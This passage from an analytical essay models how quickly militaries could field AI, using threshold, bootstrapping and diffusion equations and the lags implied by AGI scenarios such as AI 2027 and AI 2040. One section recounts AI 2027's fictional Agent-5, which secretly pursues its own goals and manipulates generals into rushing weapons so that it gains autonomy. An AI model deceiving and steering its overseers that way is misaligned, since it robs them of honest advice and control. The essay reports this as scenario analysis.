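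The commentary *Lab vs. Life* suggests two replies. AI might adapt to a job, whereas earlier technologies required people to restructure the job around them. A few bold adopters might also out-compete cautious ones and force everyone to adopt AI faster. Both replies resemble Krueger's argument, and the second depends on competition.

Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their analysis, and Krueger writes mainly about businesses, so applying either view to armed forces takes some care. Krueger's point about scarce labor applies well. Test engineers, contract specialists and software developers with security clearances are in short supply, and AI could do much of their work. The point about the star employee applies less well, because even a star can't start on a classified program without a clearance, and an AI system would need permission to run on the classified network.

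The sales argument is the weakest. A company that refuses to adopt AI may lose customers to one that adopts it, but a ministry of defense has no domestic competitor. It is the only buyer, it writes the rules for its suppliers, and it can refuse a free trial. Krueger's example of Uber, which broke taxi laws until it had too many customers for regulators to shut it down, has no obvious equivalent when the customer and the regulator are the same government. A rival military creates competitive pressure, but in peacetime nobody knows for certain who has fallen behind. Lobbying may work better, since a legislature has to approve the money.

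Some of Narayanan and Kapoor's premises also fit militaries poorly. Their estimate that diffusion takes decades is for a technology spreading through millions of separate firms and households, while a military can order its units to adopt a system. Their view is also partly advice. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, where they first set it out, presents it as a description, a prediction and a prescription. A reader can agree that people should keep AI under close supervision and still doubt that a government losing a war would do so.

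Their distinction between capability and power transfers best to military adoption. A military's lag drops only when the AI is good enough and the military permits its use, so the threshold in the model should be at the later of those two dates. If AI passes the critical level in year 3 but officials don't clear it for use until year 6, the threshold should be at year 6. A single buyer could also drop its restrictions suddenly, for example at the start of a war. That would look like a capability threshold in a chart of lag over time, but a political decision would have caused it.

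### How much the threshold date matters

For an accumulated-work lag, suppose fielding goes at today's pace until T years after it starts, and s times as fast after that. By year T the effort has completed T years of baseline work, and the remaining W − T years take (W − T)/s. The total is

L = T + (W − T)/s = W/s + T × (1 − 1/s)

Suppose W = 10 and the speed-up is tenfold. If the speed-up comes in year 3, the remaining seven years of work take 0.7 years, for a lag of 3.7 years. If it comes in year 6, the lag is 6.4 years. Each year's delay in reaching the threshold delays fielding by 1 − 1/10, or 0.9 years, because the effort does one year of work in that time instead of ten. This holds as long as the threshold comes before the effort would have finished without the speed-up.

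Once the speed-up is large, its exact size hardly matters compared with the date of the threshold. With the threshold in year 6, raising the speed-up from 10-fold to 100-fold cuts the lag only from 6.4 years to 6.0. A forecaster who expects a sharp threshold should therefore spend most of their effort estimating its date.

Better AI might also make the earlier work useless, for example by suggesting a different design. If the team has to redo everything, the lag is T + W/s:

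| Threshold passed | Earlier work still counts | Earlier work redone |
|---|---|---|
| Year 3 | 3.7 years | 4.0 years |
| Year 6 | 6.4 years | 7.0 years |

Redoing six years of work adds only about seven months, since the team now works ten times as fast. But with a twofold speed-up in year 6, starting over would take until year 11. The team would do better to keep the old design, which it could finish in year 8 with the new AI.

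These figures leave out the floor, the part of the lag that AI cannot shorten. If two of the ten years are fixed and come at the end, the lags rise from 3.7 and 6.4 years to 5.5 and 8.2, assuming work done before the threshold still counts. If the two fixed years come at the start, the lags don't change, because all work before the threshold goes at today's pace anyway.

### Bunching and overtaking

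A threshold makes projects that began years apart finish close together. Suppose the tenfold speed-up comes six years from now. A ten-year project that starts today finishes in year 6.4, one that starts in year 3 finishes in year 6.7, and one that starts in year 6 finishes in year 7.0. The first and last projects start six years apart but finish about seven months apart. If teams have to redo all earlier work, all three projects finish in year 7.0. A military's strength could therefore rise abruptly, as many new systems arrive within months of each other. These arrivals would also put pressure on test ranges and training units, which the model assumes are always available.

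A later project overtakes an earlier one if it finishes first. A project that starts in year u finishes in year u + L(u), so overtaking can happen only where L falls by more than one year per year. A start-date lag can fall that fast. With the same threshold in year 6, a project that starts today and keeps using today's AI finishes in year 10, while one that starts in year 6 finishes in year 7.

The smooth decline discussed earlier can also produce overtaking. If lag follows a logistic curve from ten years to one, it falls faster than one year per year at its steepest point when the middle four-fifths of the drop takes less than about 9.9 years.

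Under accumulated work, overtaking is impossible between projects with the same baseline work and the same speed-up. On any given date, both advance at the same pace, so the earlier project never loses its head start. More formally, a project that starts in year u finishes in the year f at which the work done between u and f adds up to W. Differentiating that condition gives

df/du = s(u) / s(f)

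Speed-ups are always positive, so a later start always means a later finish. In the example, the ratio is 1/10 for projects that start before the threshold and finish after it, so starting a year later delays the finish by only about five weeks.

The result depends on the projects requiring equal work and AI speeding them up equally. A later project can overtake an earlier one if it needs less work, perhaps because its design is simpler or because the earlier project must first undo old contracts and wiring. It can also overtake if it has better AI. This matters most between rival militaries, where one side may have stronger models or clear them for use more quickly. A force could lose a head start of several years if its program is locked into old tools and its rival's is not.

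### When it pays to wait

If starting later can mean finishing earlier, a military has a reason to wait. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) examines a similar choice for companies, using a real-options model, which puts a value on being able to decide later. A company can deploy AI now, run a pilot, or wait one period and decide after seeing how good the next AI is. Deployment brings benefits immediately, but the installed system captures only a fraction ρ of later AI progress. A pilot costs less, and the company learns something useful from it while keeping the main decision open. Waiting is free, but the company learns nothing from it.

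The fraction ρ works much like the difference between the two kinds of lag. A system with ρ = 0 keeps the AI it started with, while one with ρ = 1 benefits from every later improvement. If the company learned nothing from deployment, faster expected progress would favor waiting whenever the probability that deploying later will be worthwhile is greater than ρ. If the company does learn from deployment, that probability has to be higher still. Expecting better AI can therefore make it sensible to delay adoption, which Tewari calls the "AI waiting paradox".

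Tewari's illustrative numbers, with today's AI set at 1 and a full deployment costing 2, give these values for each choice:

| Expected level of next AI | ρ | Deploy now | Pilot | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 0.2 | −0.10 | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| 1.8 | 0.8 | 0.36 | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| 2.4 | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.73 | 0.16 |
| 2.4 | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.16 |

A pilot is the best choice when ρ is low, but immediate deployment becomes best once ρ reaches about 0.48 if the next AI is expected to reach 1.8, or about 0.73 if it is expected to reach 2.4. Waiting without a pilot is best only if a pilot would teach too little to justify its cost and deploying now isn't worthwhile. Greater uncertainty about the next AI, including whether it will soon cross a threshold, also favors pilots and waiting, because a company that hasn't committed can still decline to deploy if progress disappoints.

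ρ will differ between parts of a military system. It may be high for the CCA's separately upgradable software, but an aircraft already built gains little from an AI that designs better ones. Under the model, a military would do better to buy the software early and keep the first batches of aircraft small.

Competition reduces the value of waiting. Tewari models it as a fixed cost of delay, and in the first row of the table, a delay cost of about 0.22, roughly a tenth of the deployment cost, is enough to make deploying now the best choice. A military that waits also risks fighting a war without the system, which could outweigh any saving from better AI. The model leaves out how rivals react to each other. Two rivals might both prefer to wait, but neither can easily verify that the other is waiting, so each has a reason to start deploying.

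Waiting also carries the risk that AI won't pass the threshold in time. If the military starts the ten-year project with fixed tools today, the system is ready in year 10. If it waits until year 6 to start, the system is ready in year 7 if AI has passed the threshold by then, but not until year 16 if AI has stalled. On average, waiting gets the system ready sooner only if the chance of AI passing the threshold by year 6 is above two-thirds, and a military worried about its worst case would want a higher chance.

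If a military can afford it, starting now and starting over with the new AI if AI passes the threshold is safer. It then has the system in year 7 or year 10, never later than if it had waited. But it may spend up to six years of funding on a program that it abandons, and officials would have to be willing to cancel that program after defending its budget for years.

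## Fielded AI that speeds later fielding

In the bootstrapping form, the speed-up comes from the AI a military has already fielded rather than from the best AI in existence, so a military that starts six years later also gets the speed-up six years later. The case for waiting assumes instead that better AI will speed up a military's work from the day the work starts. That assumption holds under the smooth and threshold forms, where the speed-up arrives whether or not the military has done anything.

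The feedback can work through staff work, learning and production, which differ in how soon they start to help.

### Staff work

In the first channel, a military gives its offices a general-purpose AI model, and staff use it to draft the documents for the next purchase. This speeds up the contract, which may include better AI for the same offices.

The Pentagon has taken the first step with GenAI.mil, its enterprise AI tool. According to DVIDS's *418th Contracting Support Brigade using AI to streamline contract support*, a contracting brigade at Fort Hood has used agents built on GenAI.mil since April 2026 to write market research reports and work statements, and other contracting organizations can reuse the agents' instructions. DefenseScoop (2026) quoted Pentagon official Jacob Glassman as saying that users had built 100,000 agents in two weeks. That figure shows enthusiasm but doesn't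 measure how much time the agents save.

Officials do report large time savings on single documents. *Army AI prototypes speed up acquisition, enable faster capability delivery* (Christ, 2026) describes a pilot in which an AI tool can cut the time to complete a requirements package from weeks to hours. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, talked of drafting a report to Congress in five hours instead of 200, according to Fortune (2026). That would be a fortyfold speed-up, but only for the drafting, and a report to Congress may not delay fielding at all. If drafting took up a tenth of the time in a fielding effort and became forty times faster, while everything else took as long as before, the whole effort would go only about 1.1 times as fast.

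Security approval is a more promising target, because new software often cannot run on military networks without it. The Pentagon is piloting AI agents for the compliance work, and its chief digital and AI officer says approval can take up to two years, according to GovCIO Media's *Pentagon Eyes AI Agents to Slash Software Approval Times*. If METR's time horizon keeps doubling every 131 days, a model that waits two years for approval will have a horizon about a fiftieth as long as the newest model's, and one that waits a year will have a horizon about a seventh as long. AI that speeds up approvals therefore gives the approving office better AI for the next round, making this the most direct feedback of the three.

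### Learning from use

In the second channel, a system records its inputs and failures while units use it. Developers use these records to improve the next version, which needs less rework, and crews who have used the first version need less training on the second. Ukraine's Delta system had a short feedback loop of this kind, with developers delivering updates to units in combat within days.

Early use also gives other units evidence about how well a system works. In Nelson and Phelps's account, less educated farmers waited for their friends to succeed with a technique, and a cautious commander may similarly wait for another squadron to succeed. *Human Capital and Technology Diffusion* (Benhabib and Spiegel, 2002) notes that people who see the first adopters' successes and mistakes may adopt faster.

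Learning probably helps most at the start, since the first hundred flights reveal more faults than the next hundred. It may also transfer poorly, because recordings from one sensor may help little with another, and exercises don't show how an enemy will try to fool the system.

### Production and the "industrial explosion"

The third channel is physical, with robots working in factories that make weapons, machine tools and more robots. This expands production capacity, so later systems arrive faster. Factory zones of this kind play a large role in the scenario *AI 2027*.

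Researchers at Forethought call the economy-wide version an industrial explosion. Davidson and MacAskill divide it into three phases in *When will AI transform the physical world?* First AI directs human workers, then machines replicate without human labor, and finally manufacturing becomes atomically precise. Forethought roughly estimates that the first phase would raise physical output tenfold, through better-run firms, more productive workers and more people doing manual work. In the second phase, the number of robots would at first double in about a year, whereas the most recent doubling took six years.

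Robots would also get cheaper to make as their number grew. Forethought expects one to five doublings in the number of robots before their growth rate doubles. If the first doubling took a year and this pattern continued, a thousandfold increase would take 2 to 7.5 years. Davidson and MacAskill also discuss the case for doubling times as short as a week, but doubling that fast depends on technology that doesn't exist yet.

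Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, gets a similar early doubling time with a different method. Binder uses the US government's input-output tables, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others, to calculate how fast an economy could grow if machines did all the work and the economy reinvested all its output. With American production methods from 2017, output would double about every year, or every 20 months if half of it went to other uses.

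Today's economy is not set up for this, because it makes too few machine tools and almost no autonomous robots. In Binder's model of the transition, electricity generation takes about four years to double and another two to double again. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, an Epoch AI report by Denain and Rivière (2026), identifies other early limits. A new robot factory takes six to nine months to build in China at best, and usually two years or more in the West. Current world output of some types of reducer, the gear units in robot joints, would support only about 500,000 humanoid robots a year. Denain and Rivière expect robots that build robots to become important only after companies have deployed many of them.

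One objection to the idea of an explosion is that some tasks may resist automation. Binder replies that if people had to keep doing one task in twenty, production could still grow twentyfold before it ran short of workers. Natural resources may also limit growth, but Binder answers that mining makes up only about 1 percent of output, so even much costlier minerals would slow growth little, although cheap oil would run out. Advanced chips may be a harder limit to overcome, because the machines that make them are complex and have long lead times.

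A more basic objection is that we can't infer what governments and investors will do from a calculation of what is physically possible. The person who reposted *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse, 2026), an interview with Binder, thought Binder's analysis showed that an explosion was possible but gave very little indication of how likely it was. Binder expects competition to push countries into it, and calls a few years of slow diffusion "a rounding error" next to the uncertainty about when AGI will arrive. A few years may not affect whether an explosion ever happens, but they do affect the balance of power, because by Binder's figures a country with a two-year head start would have four times the production of its rival.

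Faster production could get a single type of weapon fielded much sooner. If output at Anduril's factory doubled every year, building 1,000 CCAs would take three years instead of nearly seven. But governments have accelerated production without robots. Denain and Rivière estimate that annual growth in US fighter production rose from 1.25-fold to 2.8-fold in the Second World War. In the first few years after AGI, converting existing factories would probably help more than using robots to build robots.

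### Closing a fraction of the gap

Nelson and Phelps's second model is a good starting point for the mathematics, because it describes how technology in use catches up with the frontier. With T for the frontier and P for practice, as before, it is

dP/dt = φ(h) × (T − P)

The left side is the rate at which practice improves. On the right, φ(h) is the fraction of the gap that adopters close per year, and it rises with their education, h. If the frontier grows at a steady rate λ, the gap settles at

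(T − P)/P = λ/φ

One can also express this gap as a lag, because practice is then where the frontier was ln(1 + λ/φ)/λ years ago.

To add bootstrapping, replace education with AI that is already in use, so that φ rises as practice gets closer to the frontier:

φ = φ₀ + φ₁ × P/T

Here φ₀ is the fraction a military would close without help from fielded AI, and φ₁ is the strength of the feedback. The table uses illustrative values to compare a military with a fixed φ of 0.1 to one with φ₀ = 0.1 and φ₁ = 0.9.

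| Frontier growth rate λ | Fixed φ: practice as share of frontier | Fixed φ: lag (years) | Rising φ: practice as share of frontier | Rising φ: lag (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (1.6-fold a year) | 17% | 3.6 | 54% | 1.2 |
| 1.0 (2.7-fold a year) | 9% | 2.4 | 24% | 1.4 |

Feedback cuts the lag in both rows. But when the frontier speeds up, the lag gets shorter for the military without feedback and slightly longer for the one with it. The feedback weakens because fielded AI falls further behind the faster frontier. With or without feedback, fielded capability also falls to a smaller share of frontier capability, so a short lag in years can go with a large gap in capability.

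If φ₀ is zero, so that all catching up depends on what is already in use, a military falls behind for good whenever λ is greater than φ₁. Benhabib and Spiegel study the same equation for countries, with an added term for each country's own innovation. In data on 84 countries from 1960 to 1995, their version fitted better than the original Nelson–Phelps form. Their estimates put 27 countries below the level of schooling needed to catch up with the United States in 1960, and 22 of these fell further behind. National productivity is very different from military fielding, but the result shows that this kind of trap can occur outside a model.

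### The imitation term in the Bass model

Marketing researchers have a similar equation for how products spread. Frank Bass introduced it in *A New Product Growth for Model Consumer Durables* (1969) and tested it on sales of eleven products. Let p be the share of eventual buyers who already have the product (a different quantity from P above). Among those who don't have it yet, the fraction that buys per year is

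α + q × p

The first term, α, is the coefficient of innovation and represents people who buy regardless of what others do. The second term, qp, represents imitation and grows as more people own the product. The rate of adoption is the sum of these terms multiplied by 1 − p, the share of people who don't yet own the product. If q is greater than α, sales rise to a peak and then fall.

The imitation term has the same form as a bootstrapping speed-up, but in the Bass model earlier buyers persuade later ones, while in bootstrapping earlier systems do some of the work of fielding later ones. The factor 1 − p also slows adoption near the end, when only the reluctant remain. *The Bass Model* (Lilien, Rangaswamy and De Bruyn, 2007) uses α = 0.1 and q = 0.41 for a room temperature control unit. With those values, half the buyers have it after about 3.5 years, but reaching 90 percent takes about 7.5.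 That slow finish makes sense where each military unit decides for itself whether to use a system. Where headquarters orders every unit to adopt it, the factor 1 − p probably doesn't belong.

### A formula for bootstrapping

Let p now be the share of a fielding effort that is complete and in use, and let the speed-up be

s = 1 + bp

where b is the strength of the feedback. At the start p is 0 and work goes at today's pace. At the end p is 1 and work goes 1 + b times as fast. Completing a small share dp of the baseline work W takes W × dp/(1 + bp) years, and adding these up from p = 0 to p = 1 gives

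L = (W/b) × ln(1 + b)

For example, if W = 10 and b = 9, the final pace is ten times today's and the lag is 2.6 years. The first half of the work takes 1.9 years and the second half less than 0.7. After one year the effort is only 16 percent complete, and an observer might reasonably conclude that AI was making little difference.

A b of 9 is deliberately large, since it means AI eventually makes the entire effort ten times faster. If AI made only a tenth of the work forty times faster, as in the staff-work example, b would be about 0.1 and the lag would be 9.5 years.

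The straight-line relation between s and p is also a guess. If most of the benefit comes early, as it may with learning, one could use the square root of p instead, and the lag falls to 1.7 years. If most of it comes late, as with robots that build robots, p² is a better choice and the lag is 4.2 years. All three versions end at the same tenfold speed-up.

The speed-up in the straight-line version grows exponentially over time, at a rate of b/W per year. A single program with b = 9 and W = 10 would therefore look identical to one that used steadily improving outside AI with k = 0.9. Comparing programs of different lengths could distinguish the two. Doubling W doubles the lag under bootstrapping, from 2.6 to 5.1 years, because a longer effort also takes longer to field the AI that would help it. Doubling W adds far less to the lag with outside AI.

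### Batch size

The formula assumes that each piece of the system starts helping as soon as it is finished. Real programs deliver in batches, so with n equal batches, the speed-up during each one depends only on the batches already delivered. For two batches with W = 10 and b = 9, the first takes five years at today's pace and the second takes 0.9 years at 5.5 times that pace.

The last column of the table adds half a year of testing and training after each batch. AI can't shorten this period, and work on the next batch can't begin until it ends.

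| Equal batches | Lag (years) | Lag with half a fixed year per batch |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 10.5 |
| 2 | 5.9 | 6.9 |
| 4 | 4.0 | 6.0 |
| 5 | 3.7 | 6.2 |
| 10 | 3.1 | 8.1 |

The feedback doesn't shorten the lag for a system delivered all at once, however large b is. Going from one batch to two shortens it by more than four years, while going from five to ten shortens it by about seven months. If each batch also adds a fixed delay, too many batches make the lag longer again, and in this example four batches give the shortest lag.

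The batches can also differ in size. With two batches and no fixed time, the best first batch is 24 percent of the total, which brings the lag down from 5.9 years to 4.8. A small first batch arrives sooner, so more of the work benefits from it.

What counts as a batch depends on where the feedback comes from. A new warship is a single delivery and can't speed up its own construction, but AI already fielded in the shipyard and program office could. For a system delivered all at once, p should measure the AI in use across the organizations that do the work. Splitting the CCA's aircraft into batches helps only if the early ones provide something the later ones need, such as flight data or trained crews.

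### What stops the loop

The feedback stops once the military has fielded everything it planned to. With b fixed, the speed-up can't exceed 1 + b, and only better AI from outside can raise b. In the Nelson–Phelps version, practice can approach the frontier but never pass it. AI may also advance the frontier by speeding up AI research, but that feedback depends on what AI developers do and continues even if no military adopts anything.

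The floor also limits the gain. If two of the ten years are fixed and come at the end, the lag in the continuous example is 4.0 years instead of 2.6. Doubling b would then save only about nine months.

Physical inputs are the remaining limit, and they can become the bottleneck partway through. Faster staff work might double the number of systems ready for production, but if the factory is already at capacity, those systems would wait in a longer queue. The speed-up would then stop rising with p until the factory expanded.

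### When the feedback runs backwards

Fielded AI can also slow later fielding. Suppose the first units receive a drone that loses its link or attacks the wrong target. Their crews warn other units, commanders demand more testing and officials add another review. The next system then faces all of this, even if it has none of the same faults.

The bootstrapping formula covers this case if b is negative. With W = 10:

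| Strength of feedback b | Lag (years) |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 7.1 |
| 0.5 | 8.1 |
| 0 | 10.0 |
| −0.5 | 13.9 |
| −0.9 | 25.6 |

Bad experience delays fielding more than equally strong good experience speeds it up. At b = 0.9 the military finishes about three years sooner, but at b = −0.9 it finishes more than fifteen years later. At b = −1 fielding slows towards a standstill and never finishes. Bad experience has the larger effect because it slows the pace as more units get the system, so fielding is slow for most of its duration.

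It is hard to say how likely this is for military AI. After the CCA prototype crashed in April 2026, flights of that type resumed within about six weeks, so one visible failure didn't lead to general rejection. Lilien and colleagues warn that most data on how products spread come from successful products and little is known about the sales patterns of failures. For the same reason, an estimate of b based on well-known military successes would be too high.

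Enthusiasm can also cause a reversal. Roman and Bertolotti (2026), in *Toward a new AI winter?*, model a network of technologies in which the growth of each one expands the market for its neighbors. When they add supply, demand and investment, the network can boom and bust chaotically if investment is too high or growth spreads too strongly between technologies. This is a theoretical model of markets, whereas defense budgets respond more to legislators and threats than to sales. Still, a military that buys many AI systems at once because of early results could have its funding cut in a similar bust if several disappoint together.

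Lilien and colleagues suggest that a studio with a bad film should advertise heavily at the start, to sell tickets before word gets around. A military that did the same would end up equipping its whole force with a system its own units didn't trust. A military unsure whether b is positive or negative has another reason to keep the first batch small, provided it is willing to fix or cancel the system before ordering the second.

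## What AGI scenarios assume about military fielding

Few AGI scenarios state an adoption lag, but many imply one by giving a date for the technology and a later date for the weapons. The most detailed example is *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting nonprofit, published in April 2025. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose models run from Agent-0 to Agent-5, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. The story has two endings, and the lag is easiest to work out from the one in which the United States and China keep racing.

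### From Agent-5 to a new arsenal

In the AI Futures Project's scenario, the Pentagon hires OpenBrain in late 2026 for cyber operations, data analysis and research. Bureaucracy and procurement rules make integration slow, even though a footnote specifies a contract outside the usual purchasing rules, with a rating that gives the order priority at suppliers. The real Pentagon has moved faster in giving staff a chatbot, though this is only an early step towards fighting with AI. Its GenAI.mil platform debuted 54 days after the launch order and had 1.7 million active users roughly six months later, according to CNAS's *GenAI.mil and Three Implications for National Security’s AI Era* (2026).

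AI research then accelerates. OpenBrain announces AGI in July 2027, begins using Agent-5 internally in November and reaches superintelligence in December. By then senior military leaders can consult Agent-5, and separate copies on secure machines handle classified material. In mid-2028, Agent-5 persuades the US military that China is using AI to build dangerous new weapons, and promises to deliver, "within a few months", weapons that can resist them. Commanders set aside their discomfort about taking humans out of the loop and speed up deployment. Chinese AIs make the same argument in Beijing. By the end of 2028 new factories produce a million robots a month, and in 2029 both countries have insect-sized drones that can poison infantry, better missile interceptors, and missiles that are harder to intercept.

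The lag depends on what counts as fielding:

| What the military has | Date in the story | Time since Agent-5's first use |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders can consult Agent-5 | December 2027 | 1 month |
| The promised weapons | Late 2028 | About a year |
| A large new arsenal | 2029 | 14 months to 2 years |

The dates for Agent-5 and the arsenal come from the scenario, while the lags are inferences. "Late 2028" is a few months after the weapons were promised in the middle of the year, and the story doesn't confirm that they arrived on time. The range in the last row is wide because the scenario gives no month for the arsenal.

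Major US programs take an average of just over 12 years to go from program start to the first equipped units, according to GAO. Doing that work in 14 months to two years requires an average speed-up of 6 to 10 times. If the clock starts in mid-2028, when commanders drop their objections, the required speed-up is 8 to 24 times. These figures understate the speed-up needed, because GAO's measure ends when a few units have a system, while the scenario ends with two heavily armed superpowers.

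The AI Futures Project presents its scenario as one possible future. When it published the scenario, it considered 2027 the single most likely year for AGI, though its median dates were somewhat later. It also thinks the AI progress it describes for 2027 could plausibly go up to about five times slower or faster. It gives no such range for the military fielding that follows. A range would help, because a reader who accepts the AI dates may still doubt the military ones.

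### What makes fielding so fast

The scenario is closest to a threshold form, since integration is slow with the AI of 2026 and very fast with the AI of 2028. Two observations can't rule out a steep but smooth decline in lag, but in the story, the change comes from a particular event, when Agent-5 wins over the commanders, rather than from gradual improvement in Pentagon procurement.

The result depends on special economic zones as well as better AI. Both governments create these zones, waive red tape in them, and have AI act as the central planner. Investors put in trillions of dollars, and people who have lost their jobs to AI work there for very high pay. Agent-5 directs them through phones and augmented-reality glasses, down to the details of building a factory. Most of the new capacity goes into building more capacity, which is industrial bootstrapping of the kind Davidson and MacAskill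 describe, starting with human labor.

Drug approval shows how much the waived rules matter. In the same year, with the same AI, new medicines arrive every week, and the Food and Drug Administration reviews them faster than ever but still "excruciatingly" slowly. The scenario therefore assumes that superintelligence can shorten the delay rules cause but not eliminate it, and that a frightened government will waive the rules for weapons but keep them for medicines. That seems a reasonable guess, but it makes the one-to-two-year lag partly a prediction about politics. The lag would be longer if Congress or the military services insisted on normal testing.

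Agent-5 also helps bring about the political decision. In this ending it is secretly pursuing its own goals, and its argument to the generals about Chinese weapons serves its aim of gaining autonomy and influence. More balanced advice might have left the generals uncomfortable for longer, so the short lag in the story depends partly on the AI being untrustworthy. The AI Futures Project thinks the story would work even if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist.

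The production figures are the hardest part to accept. A million robots a month is 12 million a year, and Denain and Rivière estimated that current world output of some joint gears would support only about 500,000 humanoid robots a year. Reaching 12 million within 2028 would mean doubling output about every eleven weeks. The scenario puts the doubling time of a fully autonomous robot economy at about a year, so most of the growth must come from converting existing factories, as the United States did in the Second World War. Many of the robots might also be simpler than humanoids, which would ease the shortage of parts.

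The narrative covers only briefly flight tests, crew training and doctrine, which take up years of a program like the CCA. Uncrewed weapons require less training, and a superintelligence could do much of the testing in simulation. But anyone who thinks even one of these stages would take two years in the real world should expect a longer lag than the one in the scenario.

### When a lead of months could decide a war

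In the later chapters of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner makes the stronger claim that a lead of months in superintelligence could be militarily decisive. He expects AGI by 2027 and superintelligence by the end of the decade, followed by AI-driven research that fits a century of technological progress into less than ten years. He compares this to the 1991 Gulf War, in which he thinks a technological lead of 20 to 30 years gave the American-led coalition an overwhelming victory over Iraq.

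At a century of progress per decade, a two-year lead is worth 20 years of technology, so on this comparison a lead of two or three years would be enough. A six-month lead would be worth five years. For six months to be worth 20 years, research would have to go 40 times as fast as it does today. A lead of months would therefore be enough only if research went much faster than a century per decade or a single capability worked almost at once. Aschenbrenner suggests one such capability, a hacking operation that disables an enemy's forces.

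It also needs an assumption about fielding. A country's lead in fielded weapons is

lead in the field = lead in capability + rival's lag − own lag

If both sides take equally long to field AI, the leader keeps its full lead, whether fielding takes one year or ten. In practice one side will field it faster, and the longer fielding takes, the more a small percentage difference in speed matters. If fielding takes 12 years, a rival that is 5 percent quicker gains about seven months, enough to wipe out a six-month lead, but if it takes one year, the same rival gains less than three weeks. Someone who thinks that months of AI progress will decide a war is therefore assuming that fielding is fast.

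A long lag also gives the rival time to steal the AI, sabotage the factories or catch up on its own. If the leader has to act before the rival has equally good AI, the lag has to be shorter than the lead. In *AI 2027*, DeepCent is about three months behind when OpenBrain starts using Agent-5. OpenBrain's overseers think decisive victory is within reach, but by the scenario's dates the new arsenal takes at least 14 months, which is longer than the lead, and both sides end up with one.

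*Strong Artificial Intelligence* (Zweibelson, 2026), an article from the Marine Corps University Press, comes closest to assuming no lag. It predicts AI that exceeds human cognitive ability within a decade and "an immediate and total disruption" to strategic thought and the future of war. Strategic thinking could change immediately, because a general can reconsider a plan as soon as the news arrives, without any change in equipment. An immediate shock to strategy is therefore compatible with a long lag in fielding.

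### AI 2040 and the course it tries to avoid

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, released in July 2026, is a recommendation rather than a forecast. Under its Plan A, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040. The project writes that without this agreement, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030. *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026), a business column written with AI help, summarizes the full document and gives a more detailed timetable for the unrestrained race, which the project calls Plan D. In that timetable, AI automates coding in early 2030 and becomes superhuman at AI research by mid-2030, and superintelligence follows in early 2031.

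The scenario refers readers to the race ending of the earlier one for what happens after that. Large arsenals appear there 13 to 24 months after superintelligence. Plan D gives no fielding date, but the same interval would imply 2032 or early 2033. Copying the old interval ignores the extra three years that the later date allows. By 2031 militaries would have more AI in their offices and industry would have more robots, and both should shorten the lag if bootstrapping works. All five project members who gave odds considered Plan D the most likely course, at 25 to 50 percent, and put Plan A at 3 to 15 percent.

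Plan A has a deliberate lag. AI matches top human experts in every field in 2035, and the two governments then pause its development to work on making it trustworthy. Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the writing, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that once everyone is confident in the AIs, perhaps around 2040, governments give them final control over the most dangerous decisions, including the launch of nuclear missiles. A president could then no longer start a nuclear war for no reason, because the AI would refuse. The lag between top-expert AI and AI control of nuclear weapons is about five years, and it depends on proof of trustworthiness. More capable AI would not shorten it, and might lengthen it if stronger systems were harder to check.

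Plan A also uses special economic zones, but for nearly the opposite purpose from *AI 2027*, where they free factories from rules so that each country can arm faster. Under Plan A, governments restrict AI-assisted growth to zones that all parties monitor, so that none can use it to arm in secret. Astral Codex Ten explains that if the American economy grew by 150 percent a year and the Chinese economy by 100 percent, America's would be nine times larger relative to China's after ten years, and the United States could easily crush its rival. According to Hamamoto, the countries also divide the world's computing power and robots by quota, with 35 percent for the United States, 20 percent for China and 45 percent for everyone else.

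The plan also estimates how long a country would need to gain a decisive advantage by secretly using chips that inspectors failed to find. Alexander puts the share of such chips at 1.5 percent and reports the project's calculation that this would take more than a decade. Most of that time would presumably go into developing the AI on too few chips, so a forecaster who used the estimate as a fielding lag would count research time twice.

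### Forecasts that stop at capability

Behind these stories is a quantitative forecast, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). It starts from METR's time-horizon trend and adds the effect of AI speeding up its own development. Its main milestones are:

- **Automated coder:** AI that can replace the whole coding staff of a company building AGI.
- **Superhuman AI researcher:** AI that can fully automate the research as well, including the choice of experiments.
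- **Top-expert-dominating AI:** AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.
- **Superintelligence:** AI that is further above the best humans than the best humans are above the median professional, by a factor of two.

These are all capability levels, and none requires a customer, let alone an equipped military unit. The model also leaves out hardware production and the automation of the wider economy, both of which a military build-up would need.

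Eli Lifland, a member of the project, adjusts the model's results by judgement, raising the chance of getting from an automated coder to superintelligence in under three years from 43 to 60 percent. One of the main reasons is that AI might speed up hardware production and the economy, which have longer lead times than software but could make a substantial difference within a year. This is the one place where the forecast considers how fast the physical world responds, and it does so only because more hardware means better AI. It doesn't estimate when a weapon would be fielded.

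The forecast capability dates have moved a lot. In December 2025, Lifland's median for the automated coder was mid-2032, with a 10 percent chance of mid-2027 or earlier and a 10 percent chance of 2085 or later. Three months later, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved project director Daniel Kokotajlo's median from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's by a similar amount. According to Hamamoto, an August update shortened the project's forecasts slightly. In late September, Kokotajlo gave about a 50 percent chance that AI would automate the whole AI research process by the end of 2028.

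These headline forecasts also describe what AI will be able to do, so anyone who wants a military date has to add a lag. *AI 2027*, written by the same people, includes one, but it comes from a story and has no model behind it comparable to the one for capability. The lag also becomes a larger part of the wait as the capability dates get closer. Whether fielding took one year or three would hardly matter if superintelligence were 20 years away, but if it is two years away, the same difference moves the military date from three years away to five.

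### Fast science and slow submarines

A scenario can also combine very fast research with a fielding lag that hardly changes. In a discussion of international security, OpenAI imagines that by 2030 AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times as fast, so that by 2040 the field would have made a century of progress. The US Navy plans twelve Columbia-class submarines, which will carry nuclear missiles and are hard to attack because they are hard to find. Before the last of them first deploys, submarine detection would be fifty years beyond the level once expected for the end of that submarine's service life.

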